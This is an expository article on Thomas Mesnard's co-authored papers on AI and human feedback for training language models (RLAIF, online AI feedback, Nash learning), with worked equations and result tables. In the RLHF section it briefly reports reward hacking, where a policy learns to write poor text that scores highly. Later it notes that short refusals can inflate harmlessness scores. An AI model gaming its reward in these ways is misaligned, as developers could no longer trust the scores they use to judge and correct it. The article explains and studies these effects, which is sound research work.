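# Thomas Mesnard's co-authored work on AI feedback and what it implies for aligning language models at scale

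## The three papers and the training method they set out to change

Thomas Mesnard is a machine learning researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind. In 2023 and 2024 he co-authored three papers on preference training, the stage that teaches a language model which answers people prefer. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2024) uses a second language model instead of human raters to compare answers, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2024) proposes online AI feedback (OAIF), which runs these comparisons at every step of training. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko et al., 2024) proposes a method, NLHF, that still learns human preferences but changes the goal of training.

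### Mesnard's part in the work

Mesnard is the only person who co-authored all three papers, but he led none of them. He is fourth of eleven authors on the RLAIF paper, eighth of twelve on OAIF and ninth of eighteen on NLHF, which marks nine people as equal contributors but not him. Guo and colleagues credit him with helping to implement the initial codebase and commenting on the draft.

Most of his other research is on other subjects. ML Anthology's publication list for him, *Mesnard, Thomas*, has eight entries from 2019 to 2024. Four concern credit assignment, the problem of working out which of an agent's earlier actions led to a later reward, and he is first author on two of those. He is also the first individual named on *Gemma* (Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues, 2024), the report that introduced Google's Gemma family of open models. Air Street Press described him as part of the team building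 Gemma when it announced him as a speaker at a Paris meetup.

There seems to be no public statement by Mesnard himself on AI feedback. The papers' claims are therefore attributable to each author group as a whole, and the idea that the three papers form a research program is an interpretation, not a position he is known to hold.

### How RLHF works

All three papers start from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe as the standard framework for aligning large language models with human values. Developers begin with a model that has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. They fine-tune it on prompts paired with good responses until it learns to imitate the responses, which produces the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) baseline. Imitation is limited because good examples are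 expensive to write, and for qualities like tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer to copy. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

The next step is to collect comparisons. The SFT baseline, or sometimes a mix of models, produces two responses to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. One dataset that Lee and colleagues used contains 92,000 of these choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

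Developers then use the choices to train a reward model, usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a score $r(x, y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Raters don't give scores, so training has to find scores that would make their choices likely. This requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model (1952), in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores.

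$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost.

Suppose summary A scores 2 and summary B scores 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that raters will pick A 73% of the time. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference. If a summary C scores 0, the model also predicts that raters will pick B over C 73% of the time. These two differences add up to 2, so the model has to predict that raters will pick A over C 88% of the time.

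The loss that training minimizes is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The loss on that pair is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, in which case the update lowers A's score relative to B's.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model being trained is now called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It starts as a copy of the SFT baseline. It writes responses, the reward model scores each one, and training shifts its probabilities toward those that scored well. Without safeguards, this process tends to go wrong because the reward model is only an approximation, and the policy can learn to write poor text that scores highly, which researchers call reward hacking.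 Lee and colleagues may have seen a mild case. Their trained policies often ended summaries with stray periods and spaces, which the team removed before human evaluators saw them.

The usual guard is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big(r(x, y)\big) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

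where π is the policy, π<sub>SFT</sub> is the SFT baseline and β sets how much drift costs. Lee and colleagues used a slightly different version that also multiplies the reward by 1 − β, with β at 0.05. At that setting the leash is fairly long. A score advantage of about 0.12 over an alternative is enough to pay for making a response ten times as likely, relative to that alternative, as it was under the SFT baseline.

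Direct preference optimization (DPO), a newer shortcut that OAIF builds on, drops the reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the reward model's score with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the SFT baseline. Lowering the loss therefore raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, without reinforcement learning.

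### Three complaints about it

The RLAIF paper starts from the problem that human labels are slow and expensive to gather. Guo and colleagues found that visibly changing a policy's behavior took about 2,000 training steps, or roughly 256,000 samples, nearly three times the size of the whole Reddit comparison dataset. To give feedback on the policy's own output as it trains, human raters would have to keep pace with training.

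Labels also become outdated, because raters judge responses from the SFT baseline or another model, and the policy then changes. Guo and colleagues distinguish the gap between the model that wrote the dataset and the SFT baseline, which exists from the outset, from the gap that grows during training as the policy moves away from that baseline. With DPO on a fixed dataset, the policy never gets feedback on its current responses. RLHF partly avoids this problem because the reward model scores new responses throughout training, but it learned from old responses and may score new ones badly. Developers can periodically retrain the reward model on the latest policy's output, which Lee and colleagues consider an effective but time-consuming solution.

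Munos and colleagues point out that a single score per response cannot represent every pattern of preference, a problem that more labels, or fresher ones, would not fix. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, since A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A. The best a Bradley-Terry reward model can do is give all three answers the same score and predict an even split on every pair, when the true split is 67 to 33. Preferences that form a cycle are called intransitive, and they can arise when raters disagree, even if each rater is consistent.

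### What each method changes

| Method | Who compares | When | What training pushes the policy toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Human raters | Before reinforcement learning starts | The highest reward-model score, less a KL penalty |
| RLAIF | An AI judge | Before reinforcement learning starts | The same as RLHF |
| OAIF | An AI judge | At every training step, on two fresh responses from the current policy | Making the preferred response likelier and the other less likely, relative to the SFT baseline |
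| NLHF | A preference model fitted to human comparisons | Humans beforehand, the preference model at every training step | A policy that no rival policy beats, less a KL penalty |

An AI judge is a language model prompted to say which of two responses is better, or to score one. A preference model takes two responses and outputs the probability that the first is preferred, so it can represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. The table leaves out Lee and colleagues' direct-RLAIF variant, in which the judge scores each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, so there is no reward model to become outdated.

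AI feedback predates these papers. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced RLAIF in 2022, in *Constitutional AI*. They trained their reward model on a mixture of human and AI comparisons, and the resulting policy, which also drew on having the model revise its own answers, did better than supervised fine-tuning. But they did not directly compare AI labels with human labels. Lee and colleagues observe that this left open whether AI labels could replace human ones, which is the question they take up in their own paper.

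RLAIF and OAIF are closely linked. Guo and colleagues reused one of the RLAIF paper's judge prompts and, like that paper, showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They also thank Lee and Phatale for help with the RLAIF and RLHF experiments they compared OAIF against.

NLHF stands further off. Munos and colleagues do suggest AI feedback as a way to get a preference model started: prompt a language model to say which of two answers it prefers, then refine the result on human comparisons. What they want the preference model to capture, however, is the probability that a randomly chosen human prefers one response to another. NLHF remains a method for human preferences, and nothing in its mathematics requires an AI judge. (Their experiments did lean on one for grading. PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, compared the finished policies.)

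Guo and colleagues ran three training losses with online feedback, including DPO and identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that uses a squared error. Munos and colleagues cite work showing that online IPO approximates the unbeaten policy that NLHF is designed to find. If so, OAIF with the IPO loss is close to NLHF with an AI judge supplying the preferences.

### The positions at issue

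The case that AI judges can stand in for human raters rests mainly on direct comparisons. Human evaluators liked RLAIF and RLHF policies about equally on summarization and helpful dialogue, and on summarization they preferred OAIF to both. How widely these results apply depends on whether a judge that does well on those tasks also does well where quality is harder to see.

Someone could accept all of that and still think the training target should change. On this view, how the comparisons are used matters more than who makes them, and reducing them to one score discards information about disagreement. The case depends on how often a score fails to capture real preferences, and on whether a policy trained on a different target is noticeably better in practice.

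One objection to using AI judges is that their feedback repeats their faults. Lee and colleagues raise this themselves, warning that a judge's biases can pass into the labels and that reinforcement learning may then amplify them. For medicine, law and employment, they would keep trained human experts as the gold standard. The objection also applies to NLHF if an AI judge supplies the preferences. If that judge is faulty, a policy that no rival beats may owe some of its wins to the judge's faults.

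## The case that AI judges can stand in for human raters

The most direct evidence comes from the RLAIF paper. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on human comparisons and another on an AI judge's comparisons, kept the rest of the pipeline nearly identical, and asked people which policy wrote better answers. The judge was PaLM 2 Large, and the policies and reward models all started from the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra Small.

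### How the judge labels a pair

For summaries, the prompt opens with instructions like those a human rater would get, defining coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. It then includes the Reddit post, two candidate summaries and a request to explain which summary is better. The researchers append the judge's explanation to the prompt, followed by "Preferred Summary=". They then take the probabilities the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them to sum to one.

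Suppose the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.60 and "2" a probability of 0.15, with the rest spread over other tokens. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.80 for summary A, which came first, and 0.20 for summary B. The researchers then repeat the comparison with B first. This time "1" gets 0.48 and "2" gets 0.32, which rescale to 0.60 for B and 0.40 for A. Averaging the two results for each summary gives a final label of 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. A reward model fits this label best when it scores A about 0.41 above B, since that gap implies a 60% chance that A is preferred.

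The judge in this example favored whichever summary came first. Lee and colleagues tested real judges for similar bias by showing them each pair of summaries in both orders. PaLM 2 L preferred the same position both times for 18% of pairs, the Small model (S) for 21%, and XS for 56%. When L did this, it nearly always chose the first summary, while S and XS nearly always chose the second. Averaging the results from both orders stops the bias from consistently helping one side, but it can't recover a preference the judge never expressed, so if position decides most verdicts, most labels end up close to even.

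Bigger judges also agreed with human raters more often. L agreed 78.0% of the time, S 73.8% and XS 62.7%, where guessing would give 50%. L's figure isn't directly comparable with the 73–77% agreement between human raters on the same dataset, because the researchers tested the judge only on pairs where the human rater had expressed high confidence, which are presumably the easy ones. Guo and colleagues, who mention no such filter, measured 73% agreement for the same judge on summaries, using a prompt that had scored 77% in the RLAIF paper.

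### Using the judge's score as the reward

In direct RLAIF, where the judge scores single responses instead of comparing pairs, the reward is the expected score, meaning each possible score from 1 to 10 weighted by the probability the judge gives it:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the expected score is 7.1. Rescaling that score linearly to the range from −1 to 1 gives a reward of about 0.36.

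Scores seem to track human preferences better than pairwise choices do, perhaps partly because a prompt with only one response has no order to bias the judge. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on ten models, using samples from the same summary, helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Scores agreed with the human labels more often in every case they report, by 0.1 to 23 percentage points. The test slightly disadvantages pairwise comparisons, though, because they averaged the agreement rates from the two orders. Lee and colleagues averaged the probabilities first, which can recover the human-preferred choice when the judge leans strongly towards it in one order and weakly away from it in the other.

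### What human evaluators preferred

Lee and colleagues collected about 2,000 sets of responses and had three people assess each set. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the evaluators ranked the policies' responses from best to worst. For harmless dialogue, they marked each response as harmful or harmless, because so many responses were equally safe that they were hard to rank.

| Policy | Summaries: win rate over SFT | Same, corrected for length | Helpfulness: win rate over SFT | Harmless responses |
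|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline | – | – | – | 64% |
| RLHF | 73% | 61% | 64% | 76% |
| RLAIF, judge L | 71% | 59% | 63% | 88% |
| RLAIF, judge XS | 68% | 59% | – | – |
| Direct RLAIF, judge XS | 74% | 65% | 66% | – |

In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred RLAIF to RLHF 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpfulness, and neither figure differs significantly from an even split. Yet the reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (74% against 79% on summaries, 68% against 76% on helpfulness). That accuracy seems to be a poor guide to the quality of the finished policy. In a side experiment with two judge prompts, evaluators preferred the policy trained with the less accurate reward model 59% of the time.

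RLAIF did significantly better than RLHF on harmlessness. But the measure is narrow, because a policy that refused every request would score 100%.

Length accounts for a good part of the gains on summaries. RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters and RLHF summaries 161, against 132 for the SFT baseline, and people tend to prefer longer answers. The researchers fitted a model that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate at equal length. More than half of each policy's margin above a 50% win rate disappeared. RLAIF and RLHF stayed about level, so the correction does more to weaken the claim that preference training helps a lot than the claim that AI and human labels are interchangeable. The researchers also tested the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, where neither method meaningfully improved on the SFT baseline after the length correction.

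Adding AI labels to human ones didn't improve results either. A policy trained on both beat the SFT baseline 71% of the time, against 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues suggest other mixtures that might work, such as training on AI labels first and collecting human comparisons afterward.

In the direct RLAIF test on helpfulness, the trained policy beat its starting point 66% of the time, even though the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, or saved copy of the model. In their conference slides, the researchers compared this with the 63% that ordinary RLAIF achieved with the much larger judge. The three-point gap is too small to draw conclusions from, but a model clearly can improve by training on its own scores, at least over a short period of training.

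AI labels were also far cheaper. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI estimate uses OpenAI's 2023 prices for GPT-4 and covers both orderings of the pair. The human estimate uses Google Cloud's annotation rate for reading about 300 words. At these rates, labeling the 92,000 Reddit comparisons would cost roughly $5,500 with the AI judge and $62,000 with people, excluding the cost of training annotators or setting up the judge.

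### Asking the judge at every training step

OAIF depends on cheap labels because it uses each one only once. At Lee and colleagues' prices, labeling the roughly 256,000 samples that Guo and colleagues needed for a visible change in behavior would cost about $15,000 with AI and $170,000 with human raters.

Once the judge has compared the current policy's two fresh responses, the one it prefers becomes $y^+$ and the other $y^-$, and training makes one update to lower the DPO loss:

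$$\ell = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)\;\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y^+ \mid x)\;\pi(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

At the start, the policy equals the SFT baseline, so the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the policy later makes the winner twice as likely as the baseline did and the loser half as likely. The fraction is then 4. With β at 0.1, the setting Guo and colleagues used, the loss falls only to 0.63, so training still pushes the policy strongly in the same direction. The updated policy then writes the next pair. The policy's parameters also affect which responses it writes, but the update ignores this and treats the pair and the verdict as fixed data, which keeps each step as simple as ordinary DPO.

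Human raters clearly preferred online DPO to offline DPO, which trains on a fixed set of human comparisons. On summaries, online DPO won 63.74% of comparisons and lost 7.69%, with the rest tied. It won 59% and lost 20% on helpfulness, and won 60% and lost 4% on harmlessness. When raters compared four methods on summaries, they picked online DPO as best 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%, and called the remaining 26% ties.

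Length is a worry here too, because online DPO wrote noticeably longer responses. Guo and colleagues grouped summaries by length and found that online DPO's still scored higher than other methods' summaries of the same length. In a later comparison by He and colleagues, with GPT-4 Turbo as the grader, online DPO had a higher win rate against a fixed reference than offline DPO on all three tasks, for example 78% to 67% on summaries. But its helpful responses averaged 654 characters against 275 for offline DPO, while its harmless ones averaged 45, about enough to decline a request, against 115.

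The size of the judge made a very large difference. With Gemini Pro as the grader, these were online DPO's win rates on summaries:

| Judge | Against SFT | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XS | 82% | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| S | 87% | 47% | 52% | 64% |
| L | 95% | 82% | 82% | 87% |

Online DPO with an XS judge improved on the SFT baseline and matched RLHF, even though the judge was no bigger than the policy. But online DPO with either an XS or an S judge lost to offline DPO, which used human labels collected earlier. Human raters saw a smaller gap, giving the XS version an average quality of 3.41 out of 5 and offline DPO 3.46.

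### Separating who labels from when

Online DPO replaces offline DPO's human raters with an AI judge and collects labels during training rather than before it. The 64% win rate could therefore come from either change or both. Lee and colleagues kept the timing fixed and changed only the labeler when they compared RLAIF with RLHF, and they found little difference on summaries and helpfulness.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of timing in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, also from Google DeepMind. (This is Daniel Guo, not the Shangmin Guo who led the OAIF paper.) They had a large preference model label one dataset in place of human raters. The offline policy trained directly on those labels. For the online policy, they first fitted a smaller preference model to the same labels, then used it to compare fresh responses during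 training. Both policies used the IPO loss, and all the preference information came from the same labels.

Online training still reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and it generally did better for a given amount of drift from the SFT baseline. To test whether this was because the online policy was trained on more varied responses, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on the result. That helped little, except on a dataset of chatbot conversations, where it nearly closed the gap. Training offline on pairs written by a finished, high-performing online policy didn't help either. The advantage seems to come from getting feedback on responses close to what the policy would write at that moment. Tang and colleagues used small models and a simulated rater, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger systems.

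Guo and colleagues also trained an online DPO policy with RLAIF's frozen reward model choosing the winners instead of the judge. This policy beat RLAIF, so the DPO procedure helped even with the same reward model. But it won less than 30% of comparisons against full OAIF. Passing the judge's preferences through a reward model evidently loses a lot, whether because the reward model goes out of date or because it is small and learned the preferences imperfectly. The test doesn't separate these two causes.

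### The objection that a stronger judge explains the gains

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback comes from using a stronger model for the feedback than for the training examples. In popular open-source recipes of the time, GPT-3.5 wrote the example responses for supervised fine-tuning and GPT-4 then acted as judge. The policy may have improved in the second stage only because it was learning from the better model for the first time. If so, having GPT-4 write the examples would be simpler.

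They tested this on several open models with a shared set of prompts. With the usual procedure, AI feedback raised win rates by more than 10 points for most of the models. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, with no preference training, did as well or better every time. When GPT-4 both wrote the examples and acted as judge, the feedback stage added little or nothing. This was despite a set-up that favored AI feedback, since GPT-4 also graded the final policies with the same prompt used in training. The pattern held when Claude replaced GPT-4.

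Their explanation is that a judge can only choose among the responses it is given. If a weak policy never writes an excellent answer, the judge can't reward one, whereas imitation trains the model on excellent answers directly. They also point out that the cost argument can reverse for AI, since a language model has to read two full responses to compare them, which may cost more than writing one good answer.

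The same-size results are the best reply. When PaLM 2 XS judged an XS policy, evaluators still preferred the trained policy 68% of the time on summaries, and with direct RLAIF the judge was the starting policy. Neither policy had a larger model to learn from, so a mismatch between judge and policy can't fully explain the results. The summary result is slightly weaker evidence because the judge was an instruction-tuned XS and the policy was an XS fine-tuned on Reddit summaries, so the judge may have kept some abilities that the policy had lost.

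Even with this reply, the headline numbers remain open to question, because neither Lee and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tried fine-tuning the small policy on PaLM 2 L's own answers, the baseline Sharma and colleagues would ask for. OAIF's lead over offline DPO on summaries also appears only when PaLM 2 L is the judge, as their objection would predict. But Sharma and colleagues used offline DPO on a fixed set of pairs, so their experiments leave out the fresh sampling that Tang and colleagues found so useful. They also say that AI feedback may still be promising if the policy explores widely enough and the labels are good. And a developer training the strongest model available has no better model to imitate.

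### AI judges in 2025 and 2026

PaLM 2 is a 2023 model, and its agreement rates and prices are now outdated, as is the size of the policies. Guo and colleagues warned that good responses are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones, and that their results might not carry over to larger models.

Preference training also makes up a smaller share of post-training than it did. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLHF as one part of post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last method bases its reward on an automatic check, such as whether a math answer is correct. AI judges are therefore most useful where no such check exists.

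In those areas developers increasingly have the judge score a response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the basic reward as

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $s$ is the judge's score for the response on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. A rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for naming a drug interaction, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor and 2 for plain wording. A response that does the first and last earns 7 out of 10. This resembles direct RLAIF with its single score broken into parts, so a developer can see where a response lost points.

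The criteria can be the same for every prompt, as in Constitutional AI, or specific to each one. Shan and Shao list Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as production systems whose technical reports point to rubric-like criteria in training. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek-V4's developers report using rubric-guided data and a reward model that writes out its evaluation. GLM-5's developers set criteria for chat and role-play data, such as creativity and consistency over long dialogues. Companies document these practices only in part, and the published methods are hard to compare because they use different models and benchmarks. Written criteria can still be imprecise, and Shan and Shao cite only moderate agreement between rubric-based judges and people on broad qualities such as helpfulness.

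Lee and colleagues used an off-the-shelf model as the judge. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes models that developers have since trained specifically to evaluate, some on judgments from stronger models and some on judgments from people.

People can keep control of the standard while an AI applies it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) turns the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude into separately scored criteria, including one for excessively harsh feedback and another for excessively soft feedback. AI feedback sets the initial weights, which developers can adjust by hand. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes systems with less human control, in which the rubrics evolve with the model during training without outside supervision, so the model helps write the standard it trains on.

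## The case for seeking a policy that no rival beats

Even with cheaper or fresher comparisons, developers still have to decide how to use them in training. RLHF and RLAIF reduce them to one score per response, while NLHF skips the score and looks for a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy.

### The objective

Munos and colleagues write $\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the chance that a response from policy π beats one from policy π′, averaged over prompts. They look for

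$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

For each candidate π, the inner part finds the rival that does best against it. The outer part then picks the candidate whose worst matchup is least bad.

The search for a policy that no rival beats can be treated as a game in which two players each choose a policy and their payoffs add up to 1. Any policy wins half the time against a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee more than 50%. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some policy guarantees 50% against every rival, which means that rivals can tie with it but not beat it. If both players choose that policy, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

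Several policies can be unbeaten at once. If two answers tie with each other and beat everything else, any mixture of the two will do. Munos and colleagues remove this ambiguity by charging each player for drifting from a reference policy, which in their experiments is the SFT baseline:

$$\mathcal{P}_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})$$

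For any τ above zero, exactly one equilibrium exists. No rival beats it when the penalty is included, but a rival that differs more from the reference policy may still win more than half of the raw comparisons.

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, give a formula that this equilibrium satisfies. In terms of probabilities, it is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi^*)/\tau\big)$$

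RLHF's optimum has the same form, with the reward divided by β in the exponent. But a reward model is normally frozen before policy training starts, whereas a response's win rate against π\* depends on π\* itself. At τ = 0.008, the value in the NLHF experiments, a win rate 1.8 percentage points higher than another response's is enough to multiply a response's probability relative to the other's by ten.

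### What changes when preferences cycle

Munos and colleagues' main example has three answers and three types of rater. Type 1 prefers B to A, type 2 prefers A to C, and type 3 prefers C to B. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs. With equal numbers of each type, B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each by 67% to 33%.

If type 1's share falls by 0.03 and the other two types gain equally, B still beats A 65% of the time. But A's average win rate against the other two answers rises to 51.1%, the highest of the three, so a Bradley-Terry reward model gives A the top score. If the shares shift the other way, B gets the top score.

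| Share of type 1 | Reward maximization | Equilibrium (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.303 | Always A | 0.348, 0.348, 0.303 |
| 0.333 | All three tie | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| 0.363 | Always B | 0.318, 0.318, 0.363 |

In a cycle like this, each answer's equilibrium probability is proportional to the winning margin in the matchup between the other two. C's probability falls slightly in the first row because B's lead over A has shrunk.

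The example exaggerates the contrast because it leaves out the KL penalty. The reward gaps are tiny, so with β at 0.05 and a reference policy that gives each answer a one-third probability, RLHF would choose A about 54% of the time, C 30% and B 16%. The policy would still change too much in response to a three-point shift in the raters, but it wouldn't switch entirely from one answer to another.

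The raters in that example are also slightly odd. Type 1 treats A and C as equals, and C and B as equals, yet prefers B to A. But people with consistent rankings can produce a cycle too, as the three raters in the first section did. Munos and colleagues get the same three rankings by giving each person a score for every answer:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
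| B | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The policy with the highest average reward can lose to a rival even when Bradley-Terry fits the preferences perfectly. Munos and colleagues take three answers with rewards of 0, 0.69 and 2.20 and require the policy to choose the worst answer twice as often as the best. Mixing the worst and best answers in that ratio gives the highest average reward, 0.73. But a policy that always gives the middle answer beats this mixture 50.5% of the time. A large lead in reward can raise the average a lot, but it can't make a single comparison count for more than one win.

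They also argue that a preference model stays useful for longer than a reward model. When preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting rewards depend on which responses are in the training data. A perfect preference model would estimate the same probability for a pair of responses wherever the pair came from, so developers could keep it between rounds of training and add new data. Real preference models learn from limited data, so they have only part of this advantage.

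### How Nash-MD finds the equilibrium

The obvious method is self-play, where the policy trains against itself. But the policy can cycle, learning to beat A with B, then B with C, then C with A. In many such games, the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium while the latest policy keeps cycling, but keeping many past versions of a language model takes a lot of storage.

Nash-MD (the MD stands for mirror descent, a standard optimization method) changes the opponent. Each step works as follows:

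1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy by multiplying their probabilities, raised to the powers 1 − ητ and ητ, and rescaling. Here η is the learning rate.
2. Work out how often each response beats this mixture.
3. Multiply each response's probability in the mixture by $\exp(\eta \times \text{win rate})$ and rescale again.

This example uses the cycle with equal numbers of each type, a reference policy that gives each answer a third, and a current policy that gives A 80% and B and C 10% each. With η = 1 and τ = 0.125, the mixture is about 76% A and 12% each for B and C. Against this mixture, A wins 50% of the time, B 61% and C 39%. After the update, the policy gives A 75%, B 14% and C 11%. B gains most because it beats A, which the current policy overuses.

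Munos and colleagues prove that, with a suitable schedule of learning rates, the policy after T steps satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau \,\|\, \pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\tau^2 (T+1)}$$

This bound applies to the latest policy, so there is no need to store old ones. But the proof covers policies stored as tables of probabilities, not neural networks, and the bound is loose when τ is small. At τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, the values used in the experiment, it would guarantee only that the divergence is below 12.5. Lowering that limit to 0.1 would take about 1.25 million steps.

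The neural-network version differs from the one in the proof. It mixes the two models one token at a time, which gives a slightly different mixture over whole responses, and it takes a single gradient step instead of solving an optimization problem. Researchers can also set the mixing weight separately from τ.

### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues built their preference model from a 3-billion-parameter language model prompted to pick the better of two summaries, which they then trained on 92,820 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. The preference model reached about 78% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size trained on the same data.

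They then trained policies for 10,000 steps against different opponents. PaLM 2 Large compared the results, using 2,000 samples per matchup.

| Weight of the SFT baseline in the opponent | Preferred to RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0% (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 12.5% | 59.8% |
| 25% | 51.9% |
| 37.5% | 56.1% |
| 50% | 50.1% |
| 62.5% | 43.6% |
| 75% | 28.4% |
| 100% (fixed starting model) | 14.8% |

The clearest result is in the last row, where training only against the starting model produced a policy that beat that model 94% of the time and lost badly to everything else. Mixing a small share of the SFT baseline into the opponent seems to help. Some of the best mixture's lead may be luck, though, because its 59.8% is the highest of six results, and neighboring settings differ by more than the sampling error of about 2.3 points.

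Munos and colleagues say that the experiment isn't meant to show that either method is better. NLHF and RLHF relied on different learned models, whose quality affects the outcome, and the team did not try to tune each method fully.

The experiment also provides little evidence about cycles. Its 14 policies fall into a straight ranking, except for four that finished within about a point of one another. A single score per policy would have ordered them almost as well. The best Nash-MD policy's edge didn't come from a cycle among the finished policies, though there could still be cycles among individual summaries.

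### How common cycles are

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that some set of scores can match every majority verdict if and only if those verdicts contain no cycle. Three responses can be ranked in six ways. When the researchers divided a population among these rankings at random, about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. In their model, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of responses grows.

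That last result is less damaging to reward models than it sounds. A single cycle anywhere among thousands of responses is enough to satisfy it, and that cycle may involve only bad responses. Liu and colleagues give a case where three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats all of them, and NLHF picks the fourth. Their model also draws each rater's ranking from a common set of weights. In a very large population, rankings drawn this way give pairwise preferences that fit Bradley-Terry exactly, so if the weights differ, the cycles come from having few raters. Cycles that remain as the number of raters grows require groups of people who want different things, as in Munos and colleagues' examples. The theorem can't show how often that happens with real prompts, which has to be measured.

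### Whether a mixture serves people who disagree

Munos and colleagues argue that a near-even mixture is better aligned with a diverse population than a single answer. In their example, the mixture is fairer in a limited sense. When it is compared with a policy that always answers A, type 1 raters prefer the mixture 67% of the time, type 3 raters are indifferent, and type 2 raters prefer it only 35% of the time. Overall, the two policies tie. Without information about who is asking, the mixed policy can't give each person the answer they want, so a type 1 user still gets A about a third of the time.

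Liu and colleagues show that, as the KL penalty approaches zero, the equilibrium contains more than one response only if no response beats all the others. Disagreement alone is therefore not enough to produce a mixture. If 60% of people prefer A to B and those are the only options, NLHF always produces A, just as reward maximization does, and the other 40% never get the answer they prefer.

In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) examine whether changing the payoff from the raw win probability to some function of it could fix this. They prove that no smooth, learnable function can guarantee a unique equilibrium matching a chosen spread of answers, such as 60% A and 40% B, even when preferences fit Bradley-Terry.

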